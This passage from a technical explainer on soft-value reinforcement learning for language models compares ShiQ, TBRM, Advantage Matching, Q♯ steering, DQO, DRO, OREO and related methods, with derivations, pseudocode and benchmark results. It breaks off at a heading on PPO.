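DPO learns from comparisons between responses. When each response has a numerical reward instead, the direct approach is to treat the logits as Q-values and reduce the error in the soft Bellman equation on stored responses. Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) explain in *ShiQ* why this works badly for language models, and they modify the equation in three steps to fix it.

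They start from the convention that leaves the reference model out of the Q-value, written here as q:

q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log Σ π_ref(a′|s′) exp(q(s′, a′)/β).

If the network's outputs are q, the policy is proportional to π_ref(a|s) exp(q(s, a)/β). Anyone using the trained model would have to run the reference model beside it for every token. The repair is to let the logits absorb the reference term:

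βℓ(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + βL(s′).

An ordinary softmax of the logits now gives the policy. Training still needs the reference model's probabilities, but using the trained model doesn't.

The next fault is the starting point. Suppose every reward is zero. The best policy is then the reference model, and training that starts from it should change nothing. But substituting the reference logits into the last equation leaves an error of β(L_ref(s′) − L_ref(s)), the change in level from one state to the next. Pretraining never had a reason to keep the level constant, because only differences between logits affect the probabilities. In the example above, the error for writing B is 1.5, larger than any real reward in it. Gradient descent would set about correcting the levels, and since the same parameters also determine the probabilities, the policy would drift for no benefit. The repair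 measures everything relative to the reference model:

β(ℓ(s, a) − ℓ_ref(s, a)) = r(s, a) + β(L(s′) − L_ref(s′)).

With zero reward and the reference logits, both sides are now zero.

What remains is the slow journey of the reward, as in soft actor-critic. A one-step loss carries it back only one token per update. Clavier and colleagues add up the equation from token t to the end, as in path consistency learning. The intermediate levels cancel, leaving

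β(L(sₜ) − L_ref(sₜ)) = Σₖ₍ₖ≥ₜ₎ ( r(sₖ, aₖ) − β log(π(aₖ|sₖ)/π_ref(aₖ|sₖ)) ).

The ShiQ loss is the sum of the squared errors in this equation over all positions t. It needs only single responses with scores, not pairs of responses or importance weights.

The left-hand side is the soft value of the state. One network can hold both the policy and the values because the probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so the logits' overall level can encode the state's value. Here is the exact solution of the two-token example, starting from the reference logits above.

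| State | Reference logits for A, B | Trained logits for A, B | Rise in level × β |
|---|---|---|---|
| prompt | 0, 0 | 1.43, 1.20 | 0.662 |
| prompt, A | 0, 0 | 2.00, 0.00 | 0.717 |
| prompt, B | 3, 3 | 4.20, 4.20 | 0.600 |

The last column contains the soft values calculated earlier, and a softmax of the trained logits gives the best policy. The odd level after B doesn't affect the policy because it cancels in the softmax.

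### How well the repairs work

Clavier and colleagues tested ShiQ on stored data with a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere. On Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations, with a reward model scoring the results, ShiQ reached about the same reward as contrastive policy gradient, an earlier method that needs two scored responses to each prompt. It reached a higher reward than both DPO and a version of DRO without its usual value network. On UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers to varied instructions, ShiQ again matched the contrastive method. DPO obtained similar rewards but moved much further from the reference model.

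Clavier and colleagues tested individual repairs by removing them one at a time on the conversation data. Without the correction for the reference levels, the loss started higher and the reward ended lower. With a one-step loss, the reward hardly spread back through the response. They didn't test the repair for sampling because of the compute it required.

The case for squaring an error at every token is weaker. A variant that squares only the error for the complete response did as well as ShiQ on the conversations and on BFCL-V3, a test in which the model calls software functions over several turns and can earn a reward at each turn. On BFCL-V3, ShiQ beat multi-turn versions of DPO and the contrastive method, but the test set had only 40 examples.

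One reason may be how the loss weights the tokens. The log-probability of the kth token appears in k of the squared errors, one for each starting point up to k. At the start of training, each of these errors equals the final reward, so the tokens' weights differ according to their position. The push on the 1,000th token is then 1,000 times the push on the first, regardless of which one mattered.

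### TBRM: one squared error per response

Yuan and colleagues use only the error for the complete response. Their method, trajectory Bellman residual minimization (TBRM), minimizes the square of

E = L(x) − R/β + Σ log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)),

where R is the reward of the whole response. This is the equation behind ShiQ's loss at the first token, divided by β, without the correction for the reference level.

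The gradient of E² multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by E, so every token in a response gets the same weight. With the paper's β of 0.002, R/β is 500 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Ignoring the log-ratios, which start at zero, the update raises the probability of a correct response in proportion to 500 − L(x) and lowers that of an incorrect one in proportion to L(x). L(x), the level at the prompt, serves the same purpose as the group average in GRPO, but the model learns it across many prompts and steps. TBRM can therefore train on one response per prompt, while GRPO needs several. However, the model supplies only one value per prompt as a critic.

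Yuan and colleagues trained two maths models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 7B, on about 17,400 problems, with responses of up to 2,048 tokens. The table gives the accuracy of the 7B model in percent. The number after each method's name is the number of responses sampled per prompt.

| Benchmark | Before training | PPO, 1 | TBRM, 1 | GRPO, 4 | TBRM, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 10.6 | 25.4 | 24.1 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
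| AIME25 | 2.8 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 10.7 | 13.1 |
| AMC23 | 31.6 | 63.4 | 63.4 | 66.8 | 68.4 |
| MATH500 | 67.4 | 76.4 | 78.6 | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| Minerva Math | 13.2 | 33.8 | 36.4 | 36.0 | 36.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.3 | 39.3 | 41.5 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| Average | 25.8 | 41.9 | 42.9 | 44.1 | 45.4 |

With equal sampling, TBRM was about one point ahead on average, and its lead was similar with the 1.5B model. The differences and the tests are both small (AIME24 has 30 problems). With one response per prompt, TBRM used a third less GPU memory than PPO and took 22.5% less time per step, because it has no critic to store or train. It also ran 3.1 times as fast as GRPO with four responses, but its average score was 1.3 points lower. When TBRM and GRPO both sampled four responses, they used similar resources.

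Yuan and colleagues also prove a theoretical guarantee for learning from other models' responses. Although the method squares one error for a whole response, the guarantee depends only on how well the data cover each individual state and action. It avoids the importance weight of the whole response, which can grow exponentially with length. This is a real improvement in a maze, where many paths meet in the same place. In text, however, the state at the last token contains the entire response, so covering that state means covering the response. The sum in their bound includes this last term, so the exponential growth can return. The experiments don't show whether it does, since they used only fresh responses from the current model.

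The scale of the logits raises another doubt. Suppose the reference model solves a problem half the time. At β = 0.002, the soft value of the prompt is about 0.999, so the level L(x) would be about 499 at the exact solution. Logits are normally far smaller, so training almost certainly stops long before reaching that solution. The accuracy gains are real, but they come from the early direction of the updates, so the theorem about the final solution doesn't explain them.

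### Matching log-ratios to advantages

*Advantage Matching* keeps the squared error but stops reading values from the logits. It rests on a slightly different fact: a policy is optimal exactly when β log(π/π_ref) equals the policy's own soft advantage for every state and action. The loss is the squared gap between the two,

(1/2β) (β log(π/π_ref) − A)²,

with the estimate of A held fixed during each update. To avoid a critic, the method treats the whole response as one action and samples M responses to each prompt. The advantage of response i is then

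Aᵢ = Rᵢ − average over the other responses j of (Rⱼ − β log(π(yⱼ|x)/π_ref(yⱼ|x))).

The paper proves that when responses are sampled from the current model, the gradient of this loss is exactly the negative of the gradient of the usual KL-penalized objective. The on-policy version is therefore equivalent to a policy-gradient method whose baseline is computed from the other responses.

When a different policy generated the responses, the loss includes an importance weight for the whole response, and the advantage is the reward minus the average reward under that policy. Strictly, this is the wrong target because it ignores the KL terms and the change of policy, but it is less noisy than the alternatives. In the experiments, the two policies were the model being trained and a nearly identical copy that generated text quickly and had its weights updated at intervals.

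The table gives average accuracy over six maths benchmarks or five programming ones, after training with 16 responses per prompt.

| Model and task | Before training | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | Advantage matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, maths | 17.8 | 20.6 | 21.7 | 22.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, maths | 35.7 | 38.8 | 38.7 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths | 33.6 | 40.2 | 41.2 | 43.2 |
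| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, code | 60.7 | 68.1 | 68.6 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, code | 63.7 | 72.8 | 72.4 | 73.7 |

The lead over the better baseline is between 0.9 and 2.0 points in every row. Part of it may come from choosing among variants. The paper compares four off-policy losses for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same six benchmarks, with scores from 41.4 to 43.2. The version with the most straightforward importance weighting scored 41.5, barely above Dr. GRPO. A hybrid that also trained on written solutions raised the maths model to 45.3 but made little difference elsewhere, and it used data the baselines lacked.

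The same experiments also tested TBRM independently. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B it scored 41.0, slightly above GRPO and slightly below Dr. GRPO. An offline version scored 39.1, even though offline training should benefit most from a method that can learn from any source. With the other base models, training collapsed under every configuration tried. *Advantage Matching* states that the original work reported only the 7B model. Yuan and colleagues also trained the 1.5B version, but both belong to one family of maths models. The collapse is unexplained, but possible causes include the enormous target for the prompt's logits and the missing correction for the reference level.

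### A separate value that steers a frozen model

The opposite design keeps the language model's weights fixed and trains a separate network to estimate soft values. During generation, the software multiplies each token's probability by exp(q/β), where q is the token's estimated soft value, and rescales the results to sum to one. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a value network that can be much smaller than the model it steers.

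The method depends on a formula from the maximum-entropy solution: the soft value of a partial response is β log E_ref[exp(R/β)], averaged over the ways the reference model might finish it. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the only unknown is p, the chance that the reference model finishes correctly, and

V = β log(1 − p + p exp(1/β)).

Learning p is ordinary classification. The trainer samples completions of partial responses from the frozen reference model, labels each completion correct or incorrect, and fits the network to the labels. This involves no bootstrapping, and the target stays fixed because the reference model does. The same trained network works for any β, since β enters only when the values are used. For rewards with more than two levels, the network predicts the whole distribution of rewards.

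The network must also be accurate on text that the steered model writes, which may differ from the reference model's text. Q♯ therefore collects data in rounds, and two rounds were enough. In each round, it starts a response with the current steered model, switches to the frozen reference model at a random point, and records the final reward for every partial response after the switch.

Two earlier steering methods, controlled decoding and value augmented sampling, used the average reward under the reference model as the value. Zhou and colleagues use a small tree to show why this is wrong for the KL-penalized objective. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. Under the reference model, the right branch gives a reward of 1 in 5% of cases and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.05. Steering by averages therefore favours the left branch, and as β goes to zero the policy always goes left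 and gets a reward of 0.1. At β = 0.1, however, the soft value of the right branch is 0.70, because a steered policy can choose the good ending once it gets there. If the reference model chooses the two branches equally often, a policy steered by soft values goes right 99.8% of the time at this β, while one steered by averages goes left 62% of the time. When the left branch is less than a twentieth as likely as the right under the reference model, steering by averages also gives the larger KL divergence.

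The difference matters most on hard problems. At β = 0.1, a token that leads to success 1% of the time gets almost ten times the weight of one that leads to it 0.1% of the time. With averages, it gets 1.09 times the weight. This sensitivity also makes errors more harmful, since the network has to distinguish a 1% chance of success from a 0.1% chance.

Zhou and colleagues steered two 8-billion-parameter Llama models with a 1-billion-parameter value network. The table gives single-attempt accuracy in percent, with the KL divergence from the frozen model in brackets.

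| Model and test | Frozen model | Steered by averages | Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 (6.4) | 78.4 (2.7) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 (7.4) | 85.1 (3.7) |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 (15.3) | 27.1 (7.1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 (26.8) | 46.7 (8.7) |

Q♯ was only 0.6 to 2.2 points more accurate than steering by averages, but its KL divergence was less than half as large in every case. Steering by averages was also much more sensitive to β, and strong settings made it worse than the frozen model. The same small network raised Llama 3.1 70B's score on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a 3-billion-parameter network raised it to 64.1%. Llama 3 70B gained about one point.

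Design choices in the value network mattered about as much as the choice of value. In validation tests, training on every partial response after the switch, rather than just one, added 1.8 points on GSM8K and 2.9 on MATH. A network that takes one candidate token as input and outputs its value did about a point better than a network that outputs values for the whole vocabulary, but it has to process every candidate separately. The same design also did better in the critics for SAC-GLAM's commands.

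In another experiment, a small model had learned to find paths through a star-shaped graph by picking a branch at random and following it to the end. Several methods that train the policy, including REINFORCE (a basic policy-gradient method), never exceeded that shortcut's accuracy, and DPO's accuracy fell to zero. Q♯ reached nearly 100%. Steering by averages did about as well, so the improvement came more from the separate value network than from the soft objective.

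Proxy tuning falls between these two designs. Developers fine-tune a small model, then multiply a large model's token probabilities by the ratio of the small model's probabilities after tuning to those before. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the logarithm of this ratio is a soft advantage up to a constant factor, so the small model's log-probabilities act as a critic for the large one.

### Cost, stability and credit for single tokens

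Reading values from the logits requires updating every weight of the language model during training, but the finished model needs no extra computation to generate text. Steering needs no gradients through the large model, which saves a lot of computation at 70 billion parameters, but the value network has to run for every generated token. A 1-billion-parameter value network adds little computation to a 70-billion-parameter model if it scores the vocabulary in one pass, and far more if it has to read the candidates one at a time. With steering, a user can also change β or turn the steering off without retraining.

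Steering looks more stable because its network learns a fixed target by classification, and a poor estimate can't damage the language model's weights. When one network holds both the policy and the values, correcting a value also disturbs the policy. ShiQ's second repair removes the most obvious source of trouble. TBRM lacks this repair, which may have contributed to its collapses. The ShiQ variant with one squared error per response amounts to TBRM with the repair added. It matched full ShiQ on conversations and tool use, but those tests used a different model and stored data. Steering's fixed target, however, depends on the frozen model. If that model almost never solves a certain kind of problem, nearly every label is 0 and the network has little to learn from. A policy that improves during training can start to produce successes that the original model would not.

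Steering also has better evidence for token-level credit. If the value network gave every candidate token the same value, the multiplication would cancel out and the frozen model's accuracy would not change. The nine-point gain on GSM8K therefore shows that a 1-billion-parameter network can distinguish better tokens from worse ones. This is more encouraging than Chen and colleagues' finding that a PPO critic hardly improved on the group average, though the models and data were different. TBRM and advantage matching weight every token in a response equally, as GRPO does, and ShiQ's separate errors have not yet shown a benefit over a single error. For models that act as their own critics, the altered job summary is still the most direct evidence of credit for individual tokens.

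No study has compared Q♯ with TBRM, ShiQ or GRPO on the same model and the same maths problems, so it is unclear which design gives the more accurate model for a given amount of computation. (The next section covers a compromise, which trains the policy and a separate value network together.)

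## How does soft actor-critic train a language model on stored responses?

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced direct Q-function optimization (DQO) in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*. In DQO, the language model supplies the Q-values and a separate network estimates the value of each state. The model writes all its training responses in advance, a program scores them, and training uses only this stored set.

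### From two losses to one error

DQO starts from the two squared losses that train the values in soft actor-critic:

- (V(s) − Q(s, a) + β log π(a|s))², which trains V
- (Q(s, a) − r(s, a) − β log π_ref(a|s) − V(s′))², which trains Q

Used as they stand, they require separate networks for V, Q and the policy. Two substitutions remove the network for Q:

1. In the loss for V, replace Q(s, a) with r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + V(s′). Text allows this because each token leads to exactly one next state.
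2. In the loss for Q, write Q(s, a) as β log π(a|s) + V(s), which is the formula for the best policy rearranged.

Both losses then become the square of the same error:

δ = V(s) − V(s′) − r(s, a) + β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)).

The error δ is zero when the consistency equation holds. One update changes the value network to reduce δ², and another changes the language model to reduce δ².

The original soft actor-critic algorithm also has a policy update, which moves the policy towards exp((Q − V)/β). DQO doesn't need this update because it defines Q as β log π + V, so the target is always the current policy. Raising a token's Q-value relative to V is therefore the same as making the token more likely.

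### The training loop

To carry the final reward back faster than one token per update, DQO uses λ-returns, which blend short and long targets. Write cₜ for the KL charge on token t, β log(π(aₜ|sₜ)/π_ref(aₜ|sₜ)). The target for state sₜ, working backwards from the end, is

Gₜ = rₜ − cₜ + (1 − λ) V(sₜ₊₁) + λ Gₜ₊₁.

At λ = 0 the target uses the value network's estimate for the next state, while at λ = 1 it doesn't use that estimate and equals the final reward minus all the remaining KL penalties.

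DQO also multiplies each response's losses by an importance weight, because the stored responses come from the reference model and not from the current one. It caps the weight at e, or about 2.72. The whole loop is as follows:

```
write and score 20 responses to every problem with π_ref
start π as a copy of π_ref, and start a value network V

for each batch of stored responses:
    for each response with tokens a_0 ... a_T:
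        c_t = β (log π(a_t|s_t) − log π_ref(a_t|s_t))   for every t
        w   = min(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), e)
        G_(T+1) = 0 and V(s_(T+1)) = 0
        for t = T down to 0:
            G_t = r_t − c_t + (1 − λ) V(s_(t+1)) + λ G_(t+1)
        value loss  += w · Σ_t (V(s_t) − G_t)²
        policy loss += w · Σ_t (V(s_t) + c_t − r_t − G_(t+1))²
    hold w and every G fixed
    update V on the value loss, and π on the policy loss
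```

### DRO: the whole response as one action

If the whole response is a single action, there is only one step and no later state. The error becomes

V(x) + β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − R,

where x is the prompt, y the response and R its reward. This is the loss of direct reward optimization (DRO), which Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* a few months before DQO. They wanted to train on single responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which users produce in far greater numbers than the paired comparisons that DPO needs.

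DRO trains a value network that takes only the prompt as input. Subtracting a prompt's value from the reward reduces noise without changing the expected policy gradient when the responses are fresh, but it does change the gradient when they are stored. Suppose every stored response to a prompt has a reward of 1, but the value network's output for that prompt stays at 0. Training would then make all of those responses more likely at the expense of responses outside the data, although the data contain no evidence that the others are worse.

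Richemond and colleagues used DRO to train T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters on the rated answers in UltraFeedback. They compared it with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which also learns from single responses labelled good or bad. Another language model, PaLM 2, judged the answers and picked DRO's over KTO's 63.4% of the time with the smaller model and 57.5% with the larger.

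The paper also tests using the policy's own logits as the values. In a shorter run, that version beat the starting model in 55.5% of comparisons, compared with 76.6% for a separate value network. This is evidence against using a model as its own critic, though the paper doesn't describe a correction for the reference model's logits like the one ShiQ later added.

### DQO's results on mathematics

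Ji and colleagues used two main models, each with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 4,096 long solutions from a stronger reasoning model, then used it to generate 20 responses to each of 8,919 olympiad-level problems, or 178,380 in all. They used Gemma 1.1, a weaker general model, to generate about 150,000 responses to the training problems in GSM8K and about 150,000 to those in MATH.

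The table gives the percentage of test problems solved. The AIME24 figures are averages over 30 sampled responses per problem, while on the other tests the model always generated the most likely next token. Rejection sampling here means fine-tuning on only the correct stored responses.

| Method | Qwen, AIME24 | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, MATH | Gemma, GSM8K | Gemma, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.33 | 76.57 | 58.56 | 39.65 | 17.04 |
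| Rejection sampling | 23.11 | 82.03 | 71.40 | 53.60 | 21.74 |
| DPO | 17.44 | 82.03 | 68.16 | 63.46 | 23.18 |
| KTO | 15.55 | 78.62 | 61.26 | 50.49 | 18.56 |
| DRO | 17.00 | 79.91 | 66.92 | 62.92 | 24.56 |
| DQO | 25.33 | 83.01 | 74.22 | 64.51 | 24.90 |

DQO came first in every column, but by less than three points each time. Its lead on AIME24 is 20 correct responses out of 900. On a third model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, DQO led narrowly on most measures, but DPO was slightly ahead on GSM8K with sampled responses.

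The hyperparameter search also favoured DQO. Ji and colleagues tried up to 30 combinations of β and learning rate for DQO, trained for up to five passes through the data and kept the best checkpoint. For DPO, they tried six combinations and trained for one pass, and they used DPO's settings for KTO.

DRO had the same search as DQO, which makes it the fairest comparison. DQO beat DRO on MATH by 7.3 points with the Qwen model but by only 0.3 with Gemma. The Qwen model's responses were much longer, which fits the idea that token-level credit matters more in long responses. But the two methods also use different importance weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of credit assignment.

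On the Qwen model, rejection sampling achieved about four-fifths of DQO's gain on AIME24 and took about 1 hour on eight A100 GPUs, compared with 12 hours for DQO. The study didn't include PPO or GRPO, so it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by training without generating new responses.

### What the value network learned

Ji and colleagues looked for token-level credit in individual solutions. In one problem, Jorge has as many baseball cards as Matias, who has 6 fewer than Carlos. Gemma's solution used x for the number of cards Jorge and Matias each have and y for Carlos's number, then wrongly wrote x = y. The estimated value was 0.67 before this equation and 0.10 after it. It later rose to 0.47, when the solution had already reached 0 = 6.

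The values dropped similarly after an error in a second solution, and rose towards the end of a correct one. All three solutions came from the training data, so the network may have memorized how they ended. A test on unseen problems, like the one Chen and colleagues ran on a PPO critic, would be more informative.

DQO can also use rewards for intermediate steps. To create them, Ji and colleagues cut each failed response into segments and had the model complete each partial solution 20 times. If at least one completion was correct, they treated the reasoning up to that point as sound. This test is lenient, because a partial solution that the model completes correctly only 5% of the time would still pass 64% of the time.

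The extra rewards raised Gemma's score from 64.51 to 65.04 on GSM8K and from 24.90 to 25.22 on MATH. With sampled responses, the MATH score fell slightly. The gains are very small given that they required 20 more completions of every partial solution, although better step labels might improve the scores more.

### The best version does not bootstrap

Gemma did best at λ = 1. At λ = 0.95, its GSM8K score fell by 4.31 points to 60.20 and its MATH score fell by 2.30 points to 22.60, both lower than DRO's scores. Ji and colleagues report that performance worsened quickly as λ decreased.

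When λ is 0.95, the weight on the final reward shrinks by 5% for each token before the end. For a token 100 places before the end, the weight is only 0.6%, and the rest of the target depends on the value network.

The earlier two-token example shows the trade-off. The response AA has a reward of 1, AB has a reward of 0, and the prompt has an average value of 0.55. The KL penalty is zero before training changes the policy. If the value network correctly gives the prefix A a value of 0.5, bootstrapping assigns the first A an advantage of −0.05, whichever token follows. The full return assigns it +0.45 if the response is AA and −0.55 if it is AB. These also average −0.05, but they are much noisier. If the network overestimates the prefix's value as 0.9, bootstrapping assigns +0.35, while the full return still averages −0.05.

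The obvious explanation is that DQO's value network was too inaccurate to bootstrap from, but the weights on the targets could also be the cause. In the definition that Ji and colleagues print, these weights add up to 1 − λᵏ for a state with k steps left, instead of the usual 1. Code that followed the printed formula at λ = 0.95 would multiply the last target by 0.05. The loop above uses the usual definition, and the paper doesn't make clear which one the experiments used.

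Either way, the successful version is some distance from soft actor-critic. At λ = 1, the update for each token is proportional to

w (R − Σₖ₍ₖ≥ₜ₎ cₖ − V(sₜ)) ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ).

This is a policy-gradient update with a learned baseline. PPO computes the same advantage if its reward includes the KL penalties and its own λ is 1, but it trains on newly generated responses and clips each token's probability ratio.

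DQO is still "soft" because its values include the KL penalties, and it still trains an actor and a critic together. But soft actor-critic can reuse an old step without an importance weight because its critic estimates the return from the rest of the response. DQO instead uses the full return, which depends on every later token that the old model wrote. The name "soft actor-critic" therefore fits DQO's derivation better than the algorithm that produced its results, which I would call an off-policy policy gradient with soft values.

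### Why whole-response weights are unreliable

Without importance weights on DQO's policy loss, Gemma's GSM8K score fell from 64.51 to between 56 and 59, again below DRO. Removing them from the value loss alone lowered the score by about one point on GSM8K and 2.6 on MATH.

But these weights vary widely when responses are long. Suppose training has changed each token's probability by about 5%, so that the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05. The variances add, so the logarithm of the whole weight has a variance of 0.0025n for a response of n tokens. If the weights are log-normal with a mean of 1, their variance is exp(0.0025n) − 1. The stored responses are then only as useful as exp(−0.0025n) times as many fresh ones.

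| Response length in tokens | Variance of the weight | Effective share of the data | Average weight with a cap at e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.28 | 78% | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 8% | 0.65 |
| 4,096 | 28,000 | 0.004% | 0.17 |

At 4,096 tokens, the Qwen model's length limit, its 178,380 stored responses would provide about as much information as six fresh ones. The cap on the weights prevents a handful of responses from dominating, but it introduces a bias. The average weight should be 1, and at this length the cap reduces it to less than 0.2.

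The weights were inexact even without the cap, because DQO divides by the reference model's full probabilities, but the stored responses came from a distribution that kept only the 16 most likely tokens at each step.

The capped weights may instead have helped by reducing the influence of responses that the model has learned to avoid. The weights can't rise above 2.72, but they can fall almost to zero for those responses, so training concentrates on responses the model might still write.

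Heavy-tailed importance weights are also a problem for policy-gradient methods that generate and train at the same time, because the responses are slightly out of date when training uses them. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lowers the learning rate whenever the effective sample size falls. Training stayed stable with responses up to 128 updates old, and on a long tool-use task it reached the same results as ordinary training 2.5 times as fast.

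### OREO: full returns without weights

Two months after DQO, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2024) derived almost the same algorithm, OREO, from path consistency learning. OREO trains a policy and a separate value network on the full return from every token, using the same squared error as DQO at λ = 1. It adds a small, separate penalty on the KL divergence at each token instead of using importance weights.

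Like DQO, OREO holds the later log-ratios fixed when it updates a token. Only one squared error therefore updates each token, which avoids ShiQ's much stronger updates to late tokens.

The maths experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with 10 stored responses per problem, and DeepSeekMath 7B, with up to eight per problem, chosen from 16. A third model, with 2 billion parameters, learned household tasks in the text world ALFWorld. The table gives success rates in percent. The ALFWorld column covers 134 tasks in rooms that were not in the training data.

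| Method | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 73.5 | 47.5 | 82.9 | 46.8 | 67.2 |
| Rejection sampling | 74.9 | 50.3 | 83.6 | 47.2 | 68.7 |
| DPO | 74.4 | 49.2 | 82.4 | 47.2 | 69.4 |
| DQO, rerun | 75.1 | 49.4 | – | – | – |
| OREO | 77.3 | 52.5 | 85.9 | 49.2 | 79.1 |

OREO leads by about two points on the maths tests, similar to DQO's lead in the DQO study. Its result on ALFWorld is more striking, where it completed 13 more tasks than DPO. In familiar rooms, though, OREO beat rejection sampling by only 1.4 points.

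In the rerun, DQO only roughly tied with rejection sampling, slightly ahead on GSM8K and slightly behind on MATH. The rerun used one small model and was done by the developers of a competing method, who don't report the λ or learning rates they used for DQO. Still, it suggests that DQO's advantage depends on the model or on careful tuning. OREO's success without importance weights also suggests that they aren't essential, though its KL penalty may stabilise training in a similar way.

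Wang and colleagues also tested token-level credit more directly than the DQO study did. A version of OREO with one policy error per response did worse than the token-level version. A version with one error per reasoning step did about as well as the token-level version, so the benefit doesn't seem to require a separate error for every token.

After training, the value network can also guide a beam search over reasoning steps by picking which partial solutions to keep. With seven beams, this raised accuracy by 11.4% on GSM8K and 17.9% on a 500-problem subset of MATH, compared with choosing the most likely token each time.

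In selected examples, the value network's estimates also tracked the correctness of steps better than the policy's log-ratios did. In a problem about Betty's savings, the estimated value fell from 0.82 to 0.39 after the incorrect step "$50 + $30 = $80", while the log-ratios changed much less. The sum is correct, so the error lay in which amounts the solution added. On a harder problem, the value network favoured the right step, while the log-ratios favoured the wrong one.

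### Soft Policy Optimization: old and fresh responses together

In March 2025, *Soft Policy Optimization* went back to one error per response and dropped the value network. It measures each prompt's soft value once, before training, from 800 responses by the reference model. The value of any later state is then that number plus the log-ratios so far:

V(sₜ) = V(x) + Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ β log(π(aₖ|sₖ)/π_ref(aₖ|sₖ)).

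These values satisfy the consistency equation at every step before the last for any policy. Training therefore only has to make the value at the end equal the reward. The resulting error is the same as DRO's, except that a measured number replaces DRO's value network.

The measurement is least reliable for hard problems. The reward is 0 for a program that passes its tests and −1 for one that fails, and β is about 0.087. If the reference model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the prompt's soft value is −0.60. But there is a 45% chance that none of the 800 responses succeeds, which would make the estimate −1. Training would then aim to multiply the probability of a successful program by about 100,000, when the correct factor is about 1,000.

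The experiment used soft actor-critic to train Llama 3.1 8B on programming contest problems for 100,000 steps. One version used only the model's recent responses. The other took half of each batch from a store of correct programs written by earlier runs, a 70-billion-parameter model and people. Soft actor-critic solved 6.3% of test problems on the first attempt with the stored programs and 6.0% without them, compared with 8.4% for PPO.

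With ten attempts, the order reversed. Both soft versions improved throughout training, and the mixed one did best. PPO declined slightly because it began writing nearly the same program every time. The test used a sampling temperature of 0.4, which makes likely tokens even more likely. A higher temperature might have made PPO's programs more varied and narrowed the gap.

Training was also about 85% faster than with PPO. The machines that generate responses needed a new copy of the model only every ten batches, instead of after every batch as with PPO.

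One shorter test supports assigning credit to individual tokens. It found the tokens where a program's chance of success changed most, estimated that chance from 10 continuations, and trained the values at those tokens towards the estimates. This clearly improved results with only 50,000 annotated programs. Adding the same continuations as ordinary training data made no difference, so the gain came from the values themselves.

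### What has replaced them

The 2024 studies were first tests, using models of at most 7 billion parameters and fairly short responses. The largest repetition of DQO seems to be the rerun with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Later methods mostly still train on stored responses but obtain the values differently.

*Direct Value Optimization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses the same squared error for each reasoning step but takes the values from a tree search, which tries many continuations and averages their rewards. In the paper's comparison, tree search worked better than a trained value network. After three rounds, Llama 3 70B rose from 34.9% to 40.3% on MATH, while the best competing method, a step-level form of DPO, reached 36.7%. The search takes a lot of compute, with up to 80 iterations per problem. *DAPO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the critic but trains it separately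 from the policy, because training both together can be unstable.

Other methods need no critic. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) uses DRO's error on responses from a slightly older copy of the model. It also uses that copy as the reference and estimates the value from a group of the copy's responses to the same prompt. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) trains on a shared replay buffer, alternating between recent responses and high-scoring ones, because training only on high-scoring ones can reduce variety. TBRM, which computes the prompt's value from the logits, appears again in *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026).

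Many of these methods omit importance weights. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) suggests that they still work because their actual target policy can be more cautious than the formula exp(A/β) implies, especially when β is small and a response's advantage A is high.

The most accurate model trained on stored responses uses the fewest parts of soft actor-critic. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (Lu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) started with a 32-billion-parameter model that already solved 85.7% of AIME 2024. The model generated eight responses to each of 6,068 hard problems, and filtering left 30,215 responses with rewards of +1 or −1. The loss is the negative of the reward times the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, which doesn't shrink or grow sharply with length. The method uses no critic, KL penalty or importance weight.

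On AIME 2024, accuracy rose to 90.9% and the average response grew from about 23,000 to 31,000 tokens. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose from 84.2% to 85.6% and the average response grew from about 26,000 to 40,000 tokens. Lu and colleagues present the method as a strong alternative to GRPO, but they didn't train the same model with GRPO, or with rejection sampling on the same responses. They also acknowledge that a fixed set of responses limits what the model can discover, so the method best suits a model that is already good.

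## Why do most training pipelines use other methods?

Most developers train language models with PPO, GRPO or a variant of one of them. PPO with a KL penalty, the classic way of training on human feedback, already optimises the maximum-entropy objective, so these developers haven't necessarily rejected it.

### PPO with a KL penalty

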